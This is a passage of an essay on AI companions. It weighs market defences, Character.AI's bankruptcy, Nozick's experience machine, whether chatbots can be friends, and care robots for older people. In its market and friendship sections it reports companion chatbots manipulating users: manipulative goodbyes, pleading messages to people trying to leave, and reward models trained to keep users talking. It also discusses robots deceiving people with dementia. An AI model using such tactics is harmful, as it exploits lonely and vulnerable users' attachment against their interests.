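| Uses a trick that becomes a habit | 30 | 5% | $140 | $30 |

Kuyda is right that subscriptions can discourage some manipulation, since the annoying trick makes money on free users but loses money on subscribers. The habit-forming trick, though, makes the most money with both groups. A subscription protects people only from things that make them cancel. In the farewell experiments, three of the five manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit, but the one that kept them longest did not.

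Fewer than 5% of companion users pay, according to research by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io cited in Rijo (2026), *Explaining companion chatbot*. A company that wants to earn money from the rest will be tempted to show them ads. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes Replika, however, as subscription-only and estimates that it earns $24–30 million a year from about two million monthly users.

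### Why Character.AI failed

Character.AI might look like a product that failed in the market because it was harmful. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a long romantic and sexual relationship with one of its characters. His mother sued, other families followed, and the company settled several of the cases in 2026. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October that year.

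Some evidence suggests that users reacted to the harm. Bates Ramirez reports that use of the app dropped after the first lawsuit. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*, cites a court filing that puts the number of current and past users at about 163 million. Only around 20 million used the app in a given month, so roughly seven in eight of those who ever tried it weren't using it regularly. But people abandon most apps they try, usually because they get bored.

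The drop doesn't seem to have lasted. The Decoder reports that the app had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day on it, more than people spent on Instagram. According to Rijo, it still had over 20 million in May 2026, five months before the bankruptcy.

The company's accounts suggest a simpler explanation, which is that computing alone cost more than the company took in. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's declaration to the court. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, while revenue from all sources, including advertisements, peaked at $5.3 million a month. Legal costs made things worse, but Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said the business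 was unsustainable even without them.

Few users subscribed, but that is almost no evidence about whether the app was good for them. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month, which at $9.99 each is about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of monthly users. Most users evidently didn't think the paid version was worth ten dollars, but some may have declined it because the free version suited them well, and many were teenagers with little money.

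Character.AI's users complained loudly in 2026, after the company added advertisements, usage limits, content filters and age checks, and replaced several popular models with one that users found generic. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of angry posts on Reddit and several forums devoted to finding alternatives. These complaints support the claim that people notice when a companion gets worse. But users were judging how good it was as company, and some of the changes they hated were meant to protect them or younger users. One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess", which suggests that the writer had stayed for reasons other than good judgement.

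The product is also set to survive the bankruptcy. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a newly formed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of just over $32 million. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. If the court approves, the new owner will keep the app running, with adult users' characters and chat histories intact. The pressure over the deaths came from bereaved families, state governments and regulators much more than from customers. A defender of markets can welcome that, since markets are supposed to include liability for harm, but such pressure is a different mechanism from consumer choice.

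### Slow harm, attachment and children

Critics argue that customers might keep using a harmful companion because the harm is hard to detect. If the nurse becomes slightly lonelier every month for two years, no single month will feel different from the one before. She will also have changed jobs and lost touch with a colleague or two, and she can't know how she would have fared without the chatbot. Researchers also struggle to separate a chatbot's effects from other causes. Bates Ramirez describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for 28 days. The heaviest users were lonelier, but the lead author from MIT said it was unclear whether the use had caused the loneliness.

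A defender would answer that people and their families do notice slow changes, such as gaining weight or drifting away from a friend. She would add that if harm is too gradual for users or researchers to detect, critics have no grounds for assuming it exists. That seems right as an objection to banning AI companions on a hunch. But it is a poor reason to trust users' verdicts, because if nobody can detect the harm, a user's contentment is not evidence that there is none.

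Users also need honest information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general allege in the bankruptcy case that Character.AI marketed itself as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". Whether the allegation is true matters a great deal to the defence of consumer choice, which assumes that companies don't hide what they know.

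Patel's doubt about TikTok raises a different problem, because people who regret the time they spend have already noticed that something is wrong but carry on anyway. Leaving a companion may also mean losing a character who remembers two years of the user's life. A user's decision to stay therefore shows only that staying hurts her less than leaving would. A new user's choice is informative because she would lose almost nothing by leaving, but someone who talks to the same character every night may lose a lot.

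Defenders can fairly say that good things are also hard to leave. Moving away from a city one loves is painful, but that doesn't make the city bad. If attached users would suffer from losing their companions, that is also a reason not to take the companions away. Both points are sound, but they undercut the argument that the market disciplines makers, because if attached users stay with good and bad companions alike, the makers of bad ones don't lose them as customers.

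Those who defend adults' freedom to use these products mostly accept restrictions for children. Mill excluded children from his principle. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that companies should keep children off companion apps for now, because nobody knows how the apps affect them and because they meet other people easily at school. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, partly in response to regulators. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of the technology trade association Chamber of Progress likened the company's age checks to the ratings on films and video games.

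Minors are difficult to keep out. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports the attorneys general's claim that minors hold 2.1 million of Character.AI's more than 21 million American accounts, about one in ten. Deepsee.io, whose figures Rijo cites, found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps carried an age rating that let minors download them. A defender would say that this calls for better enforcement, and as far as adults are concerned, that is probably right. But until enforcement improves, the "users" said to have chosen these products include many minors, whose choices the defender wouldn't count.

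### What has to be true for the defence to work

The defence depends most on whether people's opinion of a companion predicts how they fare later. If people who say after a month that a companion helps them are doing better a year on than similar people who never had one, Zuckerberg's principle is well supported. If they are just as pleased with it but lonelier, the principle fails in the cases that matter. The market-discipline argument also requires that people whom a companion makes worse off leave it sooner than people it helps, even after they have become attached. Zuckerberg's appeal to unmet demand works only if companions mostly fill hours that people would otherwise have spent alone, rather than take the place of the friends they say they want.

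## The objection that real contact has a value no simulation supplies

Suppose that, as the defenders hope, the nurse is calm after a year of confiding in ChatGPT, is no lonelier than before and remains happy with her choice. Some critics would say she has still missed something, because nobody was listening to her on those evenings.

This objection could mean that a person's bond with a chatbot isn't friendship, that it has no value, or that it is worse for them than what they would otherwise have had. People can easily argue for one of these claims and assume they have proved the others. A chat with a barber usually isn't friendship, but most people would say it has some value, and it leaves someone worse off only if it replaces something better, such as an evening with friends.

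### Nozick's experience machine

The best-known argument that simulated experience lacks something important is Nozick's (1974) thought experiment *The Experience Machine*, which asks readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could give them any experience they wanted by stimulating their brains. A customer would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her head, believing that she was really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years, she would come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years of experiences from a large library. To rule out some practical reasons for refusing, Nozick added that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside, and told readers to ignore the question of who would maintain the machines.

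Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the machine, and suggested three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or any other sort of person. Finally, the machine would confine them to a human-made world, with no contact with any deeper reality. Nozick then imagined better machines. One would first turn users into whatever sort of people they wished to be, and another would produce in the world whatever results they would have achieved. He still found these machines disturbing, because they would live people's lives for them.

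The argument targets hedonism and any other theory on which only how life feels from the inside matters. If such a theory were true, nobody would have a reason to turn down a machine that provides better experiences. People think they have one, so they must care about something besides how life feels.

This argument is about what people care about, and showing what is good for them takes a further step. Most people want to be rich, but someone who doesn't care about money isn't making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference that the best explanation for so many people valuing contact with reality is that it really is valuable. Nozick took much the same view in 1989, holding that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. He also gave an example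 that doesn't involve a machine. Few parents would wish their child a happy life that rested on deceptions the child never discovered, with friends who sneered in private and a spouse who was secretly unfaithful.

### How an AI companion differs from the machine

The nurse knows that ChatGPT is a program, she can close it whenever she likes, and in the morning she goes to work. Much of Nozick's argument therefore doesn't apply to her. He objected to spending a whole life plugged in, and in 1989 he said he wasn't telling people never to do it. He thought a short spell might teach them something, or give pleasures that would be "quite acceptable in limited doses".

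The nurse's knowledge probably makes the most difference, since her happiness, unlike the deceived child's, doesn't depend on false beliefs. But Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, points out that people can correctly judge that a chatbot doesn't care about them and still constantly experience it as caring.

The nurse's evening was also only partly simulated, because she really worked out what to say to her manager and could say it the next day, whereas in the tank she would only have seemed to work it out. The only thing missing was a friend. Nozick's argument therefore supports a narrower claim here, that people want someone to actually care about them and not just to feel as if someone does. Nozick also thought people want to share reality with others, and he found it distressing that each user of the machine would be alone in her own illusion.

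In *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, Vlad thinks the freedom to leave makes the technology more dangerous. She imagines a machine with sessions of about an hour, whose users remember their real lives and can stop at any time. She predicts that far more people would accept this offer than Nozick's, and that some would gradually neglect their families while telling themselves they could always go back. Her thought experiment can't show how many people would do this. But if she is right about a sizeable minority, being able to close the window protects the nurse less than it seems to.

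### What people choose when researchers offer them the machine

Nozick's argument depends on why people refuse to plug into the experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that they don't want to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real. Such a preference for keeping things as they are, when irrational, is called status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a standard demonstration, in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the students should have preferred the one they didn't get, but only about 10% swapped.

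De Brigard tested his suspicion by reversing Nozick's offer. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. Vlad reports that 87% chose to stay in the machine when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 46% when told nothing about their real lives. The last figure rose to 59% when students were told that life outside was not at all like the life they knew. De Brigard concluded that people's reaction to Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality.

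That goes too far. Each of the three main groups had only 24 students, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the offer also reverses status quo bias, which then favours the machine. Attachment to the status quo also can't explain why 54% of the students who heard nothing about their real lives were willing to give up everything they knew for those lives.

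Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He first put Nozick's own offer to 79 people, and 16% accepted. He then asked 82 people about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. 54.5% thought he should pick the machine.

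Weijers (2018) breaks down the difference between the two results in a set of slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*. About 16 percentage points came from removing distracting details from the story, 12 from having people choose for a stranger, and another 12 from dividing the stranger's life equally between machine and reality. So status quo bias explains part of the refusal, but some of it comes from people not accepting the story's premises. About a third of those who turned down Nozick's offer ignored one of its conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break.

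Rowland noticed that Boris's life in the machine is much more enjoyable, so people who value reality might still choose the machine for him because they think the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of reality. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people to choose between them, and 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

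The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection, replying that only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference, and that people who thought so should have split about evenly between the options. This reply seems good, but when people give up nothing by choosing reality, anyone who suspects that it matters even slightly has a reason to choose it, so we learn little from the result about how much it matters.

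Two later experiments by Weijers examined the loss of other people as well as the loss of reality. In both, the machine offers its user enhanced versions of her favourite people, none of them real. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought they should accept. Another 101 were also told that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of contact whether or not they accepted. In this group, 68% thought they should accept.

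| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| Already inside; really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| Already inside; really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Already inside; real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |
| Updated offer | 140 | 42% |
| Updated offer; family and friends already gone | 101 | 68% |

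The last two rows suggest that people stay in reality largely because of the people they know. Participants may also have felt freer to leave reality when they had nobody to leave behind. They were told to ignore the effects on others, but participants in these studies often can't.

Overall, nearly everyone prefers reality when choosing it means giving up no pleasure, and about half would give it up for enough pleasure. Rowland thinks that many people value both but give pleasure more weight. If so, phoning her friend would have had some value for the nurse that the chat lacked, but a miserable enough call could still have been the worse choice. Using a companion also means giving up much less than entering the tank does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 29% of people would use the machine, while 53% would take a pill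 that improved how they felt without changing their perception of the world. The chatbot is like the pill in this respect, since the nurse still has her job, flat and friends when she logs off.

### Whether a chatbot can be a friend

Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, use Aristotle's account of friendship to explain what is missing when a friend is a simulation, which the experience machine leaves largely unexplained. On this account, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, they both know and welcome this, and they share part of their lives, for example by talking, playing basketball or celebrating birthdays. A chatbot can't care about anyone, so it can't be a friend in this sense. Lott and Hasselberger accept this familiar point, but they think people overlook that nobody can sensibly care about a chatbot for its own sake.

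Lott and Hasselberger explain this by comparing a car with a camel. What counts as good condition for a car depends on what people want cars for, but a camel has a good of its own, because its health doesn't depend on anyone's plans for it. Caring about something for its own sake means treating its good as important apart from anyone else's purposes, so it makes sense to care about a camel this way but not a car. Someone might polish a car because it is beautiful or because it belonged to his father, but it would be strange to say he did it for the car's sake. They think chatbots are like cars, because people build them for human purposes and judge them by how well they serve those purposes.

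A user might reply that she loves the character, not the software. In response, Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the character would be doing better, but the product would be broken. Because the makers decide even whether the character is happy, Lott and Hasselberger conclude that it is a tool too. They also mention the Replika users who were distraught in 2023 when the company removed erotic role play. One compared the change to losing a best friend. But most seem to have missed what Replika had given them, and few worried that Replika itself was suffering.

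What something was made for can't settle the matter alone. People bred lapdogs for company, and a lapdog still has a good of its own. Lott and Hasselberger would agree, since a dog is a living being and not a mere tool. So their argument rests on the claim that today's chatbots have no needs or interests, which anyone who thinks a chatbot might be conscious will dispute. They limit their conclusion to existing systems.

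If Lott and Hasselberger are right, the nurse's chatbot is not her friend, and she also misses one of the pleasures of friendship. When her friend gets a better job, the nurse is delighted for her, because the friend's good has become part of her own. She can't be delighted for ChatGPT. That is a real loss compared with friendship, but the chats still have some value, and Lott and Hasselberger accept that AI companions may benefit some people.

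They go further and call a technological fix for loneliness a conceptual confusion, arguing that only genuine friendship truly solves it. A definition of friendship can't establish this. A radio can make an empty house feel less lonely even though it isn't a friend, and we need experiments to find out whether a chatbot does so for more than an evening.

### The case for friendship with an AI

In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers (2023) argue that followers of Aristotle ask too much of friends. Two children who enjoy playing together are friends, although neither is a model of virtue. Munn and Weijers's own definition of friendship requires only that a clear majority of the interactions be rewarding and that each party have positive intentions towards the other.

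Munn and Weijers don't think friendship requires any particular feelings. A stoical friend may help a grieving person more than a friend who is overcome by grief. People with depersonalisation disorder can lose the ability to feel affection, but they still understand what their friendships are worth and act to keep them. Munn and Weijers also don't think a friendship must be between equals, since people with severe intellectual disabilities have real friendships with people without such disabilities.

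Munn and Weijers conclude that friendship with an AI is probably already possible by this definition. They assume that people who pay for a chatbot for years find it rewarding. Some Replika users feel bad about resetting their companion because of what that would do to it, which Munn and Weijers count as a positive intention, though Lott and Hasselberger would count it as a confusion. Munn and Weijers also say developers can program an AI to aim at the user's well-being. They think we could be surer of its goodwill than of another person's, because nobody can look inside a human friend's mind.

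But developers can give a companion other aims. Chai trained its reward model to predict whether the user would write again, and several companion apps sent pleading messages to people who tried to leave. Munn and Weijers hold that a con artist is not a friend, even if he feels bad about the con, because his intentions are bad. A companion trained to keep people talking, regardless of how that affects them, would seem not to be a friend for the same reason. Even on this generous definition, whether a chatbot is a friend depends on how its maker trained it, which users usually can't see. Continued payment doesn't prove the relationship is rewarding, since attached users may pay because leaving hurts.

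Munn and Weijers appeal to functionalism to explain how something without feelings could care. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for instance, is roughly whatever state is caused by injury and makes a creature try to escape. Anything with the right organisation could then be in pain or care about someone, whether it is made of cells or silicon. Munn and Weijers suggest that an AI does enough to count as caring if it makes people feel cared for. A stricter functionalist would want more, because a good actor can make someone feel cared for too. Such a functionalist might ask whether the system has some internal state that keeps track of how the nurse is doing and leads it to help her, even when this means a shorter conversation.

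Other defenders of AI friendship argue that friendship consists in how the parties behave towards each other, whatever their inner states. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, discusses several of them, including the philosopher John Danaher, who argues that people can judge whether someone is a friend only from that person's behaviour. He thinks that if consistent kindness is enough evidence of friendship in a person, it would be arbitrary to reject the same evidence from a robot.

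Prvulovich replies that we have other evidence. An audience watching a perfect performance of grief knows that the performer is an actor. We also know roughly how language models produce text, and he thinks this makes it very unlikely that they feel anything. The background evidence suggests that other people do have feelings, since each of us has them and has good reason to think that similar creatures do too.

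He also thinks Munn and Weijers's definition is too broad. A nurse may care about a patient in both intention and deed, and the patient may wish her well and enjoy their talks, without the two being friends. The nurse who wrote to ChatGPT probably meets both conditions with half the patients on her ward, yet when she gets home she still thinks of ringing a friend. Prvulovich suggests that she partly wants someone to have singled her out. This seems a strong objection to the definition, but it doesn't show that time with a patient or a chatbot has no value.

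### Whether one-sided bonds damage the capacity for friendship

In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* (2026), the first of two linked essays, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that bonds with chatbots are not friendships. In the second, she argues that some of these bonds are bad in themselves. A person who bonds with a chatbot as she would with a friend is trying to use her capacity for friendship, and she is bound to fail because the chatbot can't give or receive care. Helton compares this to blocking someone's way on the pavement, which is bad even if the person can walk freely everywhere else and comes to no further harm. The argument doesn't apply to someone who uses a chatbot to relieve boredom or practise small talk, because she isn't attempting friendship.

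In a comment on Helton's essay, Luke Roelofs objects that blocking someone is wrong because it frustrates what she is trying to do. Someone who ties her own legs together for a comedy act has not been wronged. Likewise, a lonely person might know that a chatbot can't be her friend, decide to treat it as one because this eases her loneliness, and get exactly what she wanted. Helton counts such people among those harmed, but Roelofs's objection seems right here. Helton's argument is more convincing about someone who sincerely hopes for friendship from a chatbot. Even then, she accepts that the comfort may outweigh the harm, so her argument doesn't show that the bond is bad overall.

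Others claim instead that bonds with chatbots make people worse at friendship. Lott and Hasselberger argue that friends need patience, honesty and forgiveness from each other, and that people strengthen these virtues by practicing them. A companion that is always available and has no needs doesn't require these virtues, and encourages its user to think about herself.

Munn and Weijers predict the opposite for some people. Someone who is shy, or whom past friends have treated badly, might gain the confidence to approach people by practising on a chatbot that won't judge her. Both predictions could be true of different users, and neither pair has tracked users' later friendships. Missing practice is also not the same as losing a skill. And the nurse who spends an evening with a chatbot misses practice at being patient with people only if she would otherwise have spent it with someone who tried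 her patience.

### What the chatbot is worse than

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being and published the book *Artificially Yours* in May 2026, asks what chatbots are good for even if they aren't true friends. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, she describes ideal friends as people who are close, enjoy doing things together and care about each other for their own sake. Chatbots can't provide that. But many human friendships aren't ideal either, and they are still good for people because they are fun, useful or educational. She thinks chatbots can sometimes be good in the same ways.

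She nevertheless feels that a world in which chatbots replaced human relationships would be a dystopia, however much fun they were. This is consistent with her first view, which is about what a chatbot adds to a life rather than what it might displace. Munn and Weijers disagree with her about whether a chatbot could be a friend, but they similarly say that AI friendships can be valuable to the extent that they are rewarding and don't replace or deter more valuable relationships.

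The value of real contact therefore counts against the nurse's chat only if she would otherwise have called her friend. In that case she gave up being cared about and a chance to care in return, though that loss could be outweighed, for example if the friend was exhausted and would have snapped at her. If she would otherwise have sat brooding, the chat replaced no human contact.

Considering only the effects on the nurse also leaves out her friend, who might have liked to be the person she rang. Lott and Hasselberger stress that people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved. They quote the gerontologist Christine Victor, who doubts that AI can relieve older people's loneliness, partly because relationships let them contribute as well as receive. Even a perfect study of how chatbots affect their users would miss the friend's loss, because she wasn't a user.

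## The defence for people who cannot get the real thing

Many people who are uneasy about AI companions make an exception for those who have no one else, because a chatbot can't replace a visit that nobody was going to make. *My boyfriend is a model*, an article about people with AI partners, suggests that companions could particularly help disabled and elderly people who can't easily meet others. American states have acted on a similar idea with simpler machines. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, cite a report that ageing departments in 21 states had given out more than 20,000 furry robot pets to ease older people's loneliness.

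The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. This person can't get the real thing.
2. The substitute is better for her than nothing.
3. Using it doesn't make her less likely to get the real thing later.
4. So it is acceptable for her to use it.

The conclusion also holds only if the substitute doesn't wrong her in some other way, such as by deceiving her, and doesn't harm anyone else. Defenders tend to leave out these conditions.

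### Whom the argument fits

An astronaut on her way to Mars can't chat with her family, because a signal can take more than twenty minutes to reach Earth. A woman with advanced dementia can still enjoy company, but she may want it at hours when nobody can sit with her, and she may ask every evening for a husband who died years ago. Illness might keep a man in bed long after his friends have died or moved away. The defence fits him a little less well than it seems to, since he can probably phone people or meet them online, and an AI companion might replace some of those conversations. The defence also covers virtual outings for people who can't travel.

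The defence doesn't cover a shy student who lives among hundreds of people his own age but is frightened to talk to them, or a busy worker who hasn't seen her friends since March. It usually doesn't cover a nurse either. But when she gets home at three in the morning and everyone she knows is asleep, she is in much the same position as a bedbound man, at least until morning.

The third premise is stricter than it needs to be, because a substitute that slightly lowers someone's chance of finding company could still be worth having. Suppose that a friend is worth $f$ to someone, a companion $s$ and having neither 0, and that a friend would replace the companion. If her chance of making a friend this year is $p$ without the companion and $p'$ with it, she is better off with the companion when

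$$p'f + (1-p')s > pf$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $f = 10$ and $s = 2$. In both cases, having a companion cuts the user's chance of making a friend by two fifths, because the user makes less effort to meet people.

| | Chance of a friend without it | Chance with it | Expected value without it | Expected value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy student | 50% | 30% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Bedbound man | 5% | 3% | 0.5 | 2.2 |

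The same product, with the same side effect, leaves the student worse off and the bedbound man much better off. The student would gain too if he used it to practise conversations and this raised his chance of making a friend.

Some people who could in principle find company are still in serious trouble. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% of whom reported loneliness. Thirty of them said, unprompted, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If they were right, it was worth using even if they might have made friends the following term.

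### What "better than nothing" leaves out

Almost anything can be better than nothing. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, discuss a study in which people in long-term care became less lonely after sessions with AIBO, a robot dog, and benefited as much as others did from a real dog. The control group got no dog. The Sharkeys point out that someone in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot, but would benefit far more from friendly company. They wonder how the robot dog would have compared with a person who sat and chatted while holding the resident's hand. They also mention a Japanese care home where residents lost interest in a talking robot after about a month, and where the director said stuffed animals were more popular.

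*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) compares having an AI companion with having none and with having a more responsibly designed one. It counts the companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off overall than either alternative would. If the bedbound man's companion sulks whenever he mentions his sister, it may still be better for him than no companion, but he would be better off with one that asked how she was. The defence can therefore justify his having a companion, but not its sulking.

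### When "cannot" depends on other people

Unlike an astronaut, a prisoner in solitary confinement lacks company because other people are keeping him from it. For many isolated people, the cause is partly circumstance and partly other people's decisions. A bedbound man might have a visitor twice a week if his council paid for one, and a cheap chatbot makes it easier for the council not to pay.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, made the classic version of this objection about robots in aged care. They observe that a care home can use the time robots save either to give residents more attention or to employ fewer staff. Suppose a home has 60 residents and 12 carers, and robots save each carer an hour a day. The manager can give every resident another 12 minutes of conversation a day, or cut one and a half eight-hour shifts. The Sparrows strongly suspect that managers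 would cut the shifts, because staff made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, which had few ways to raise more money.

The Sharkeys think even robot cleaners could leave residents lonelier, because many residents get much of their human contact from human cleaners. Families might also cut back on contact. The Sharkeys imagine a relative saying, "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to".

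This is a serious objection to what councils, care homes and families might do, but it gives the bedbound man no reason to delete his companion, since he would still have no visitor. However, thousands of people might each be right to accept a companion, and the council might then take their acceptance as evidence that they don't need visitors. Still, the Sparrows inferred the cuts from care homes' budgets rather than observing them in homes that had already brought in robots.

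Human care can also be bad. The Sharkeys quote a woman who found her husband almost in tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. A nurse told her not to worry, as they would have changed the sheets. A machine he controlled would have served him better, although he needed help rather than company.

The Sparrows propose asking older people what they want. Asking whether they would prefer robot carers to no carers misstates the choice, because the alternatives should include more expensive human care, shorter visits from human carers, and different priorities for public spending. The Sparrows would put these options to a representative group of older people who had time to deliberate and could question both roboticists and critics. They expect such a group to reject most uses of robots in care.

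### Whether companions widen the gap

If public services give machines to people who can't afford human carers, human contact could become a privilege of the wealthy, as Arslanagic-Wakefield fears in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*. In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan are instead concerned with inequality between people with many relationships and people with few.

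According to SmarterArticles, three researchers argue that people with strong families and friendships tend to use AI companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation, while isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute. Isolated users then get less practice with other people and may gradually lose social skills, which would make company harder to find. The researchers also borrow a model from safety science, in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. An isolated user may have no friend to notice that she is withdrawing and no therapist, and her government may regulate her app like any other consumer product. They consider the gap in regulation the most urgent.

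Their paper builds a framework from earlier studies and includes no new trial. The framework resembles a 2002 finding by Robert Kraut and colleagues that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. But the early internet at least put lonely users in touch with other people.

The gap can widen without making isolated people worse off. If companions benefit well-connected people by 3 units and isolated people by 1, inequality grows, but taking the companions away from isolated people would leave them 1 unit worse off. The paper's main challenge to the defence is its claim about lost skills, which contradicts the third premise. That claim matters most for someone like the student, who would otherwise be practising those skills. The bedbound man has few people to practise with, whether or not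 he has a companion, but he would need the skills if he recovered.

### When people lower their hopes

After two years with a companion, the bedbound man might say he no longer wants visitors. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, one that a person has adjusted to fit what is available. The usual illustration is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. If the man's preference is like the fox's, his contentment is weak evidence that the companion is good for him. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) raise the related worry that users form deep attachments to products that promise intimacy but can't offer a reciprocal relationship.

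In her theory of capabilities, Martha Nussbaum assesses people's lives by what they are able to do rather than by how content they are. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Care robots and the future of ICT-mediated elderly care*, summarises her list of ten capabilities that human dignity requires to some minimum level. One is affiliation, being able to live with and towards others. On this view, a man who can't see anyone lacks something important even if he is cheerful. Coeckelbergh adds that technology changes what affiliation involves, so cutting people off from the internet now damages their social lives. He thinks robots could come to matter in the same way. But the internet matters here because it connects people to one another, which a chatbot doesn't do by itself.

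Adapting to a loss is often sensible. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love conducting has adjusted her preferences, and it would be insulting to tell her that her enthusiasm isn't real. If nobody is ever going to visit a bedbound man, longing for visitors only makes him miserable. But his lower hopes harm him if a volunteer offers to come on Thursdays and he turns her down because he has lost the habit of company. Continuing to offer visits is one way to find out whether his lower hopes are harming him like this.

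Another option is to ask people before they have had to adapt. When Berridge and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults in June 2020, 69% thought that a talking artificial companion would not make them feel less lonely, as did 76% of those aged 65 and over. These respondents had little reason to talk themselves into liking a machine, since 80% lived with someone else, but this also meant that few of them knew what it was like to have no one. They were also imagining products much less capable than today's chatbots.

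### False comfort in dementia care

The Sparrows have another objection, which would apply even if robots never replaced any carers. They think people who feel loved by a robot nearly always hold a false belief about it, consciously or not. Yet most people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. The false belief therefore doesn't give them what they want, and anyone who deliberately encourages it treats them as objects to manipulate, even if the aim is to make them happy. The Sparrows accept that a robot might amuse someone who has no illusions about it, but compare this to having an interesting view from the window.

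They cite Nozick's experience machine in support. His argument is more troubling here than in the nurse's case, because a woman with advanced dementia may not know she is talking to a machine and can't decide to stop believing in it.

Sharkey and Sharkey reply that the benefits may not depend on deception. People can enjoy treating a robot as if it were alive while knowing that it isn't, much as they do with characters in a play. The robot may also help by giving people something to talk about. One 84-year-old man with the after-effects of a stroke talked to his children much more after he got a robot dog. But people with advanced dementia may lose the ability to tell pretence from belief, so this reply works least well for the people the Sparrows' objection mainly concerns.

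Coeckelbergh goes further and denies that deception in care is always wrong, since carers must also consider what a particular person is able to understand. Many care workers seem to agree. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (2023), staff and managers often went along with residents who took robot pets for real animals, and considered the residents' wellbeing more important than the deception. But a doctor quoted in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (2019) said, "I worry about deceiving people." *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* (2017) argues that such deception is hardly ever justified, because care staff could give more help instead. By that reasoning, the deception is easier to excuse when no staff are free than when a manager has caused the shortage by cutting a shift.

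The subject of the false belief also matters. A woman who thinks her robot cat is a real cat is probably not missing much. But if a robot speaks to her in her son's voice, she may believe that he has visited and stop asking for him, and the staff may stop ringing him. An older participant in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025) said of a robot with a loved one's voice, "That would deceive me, I don't want that."

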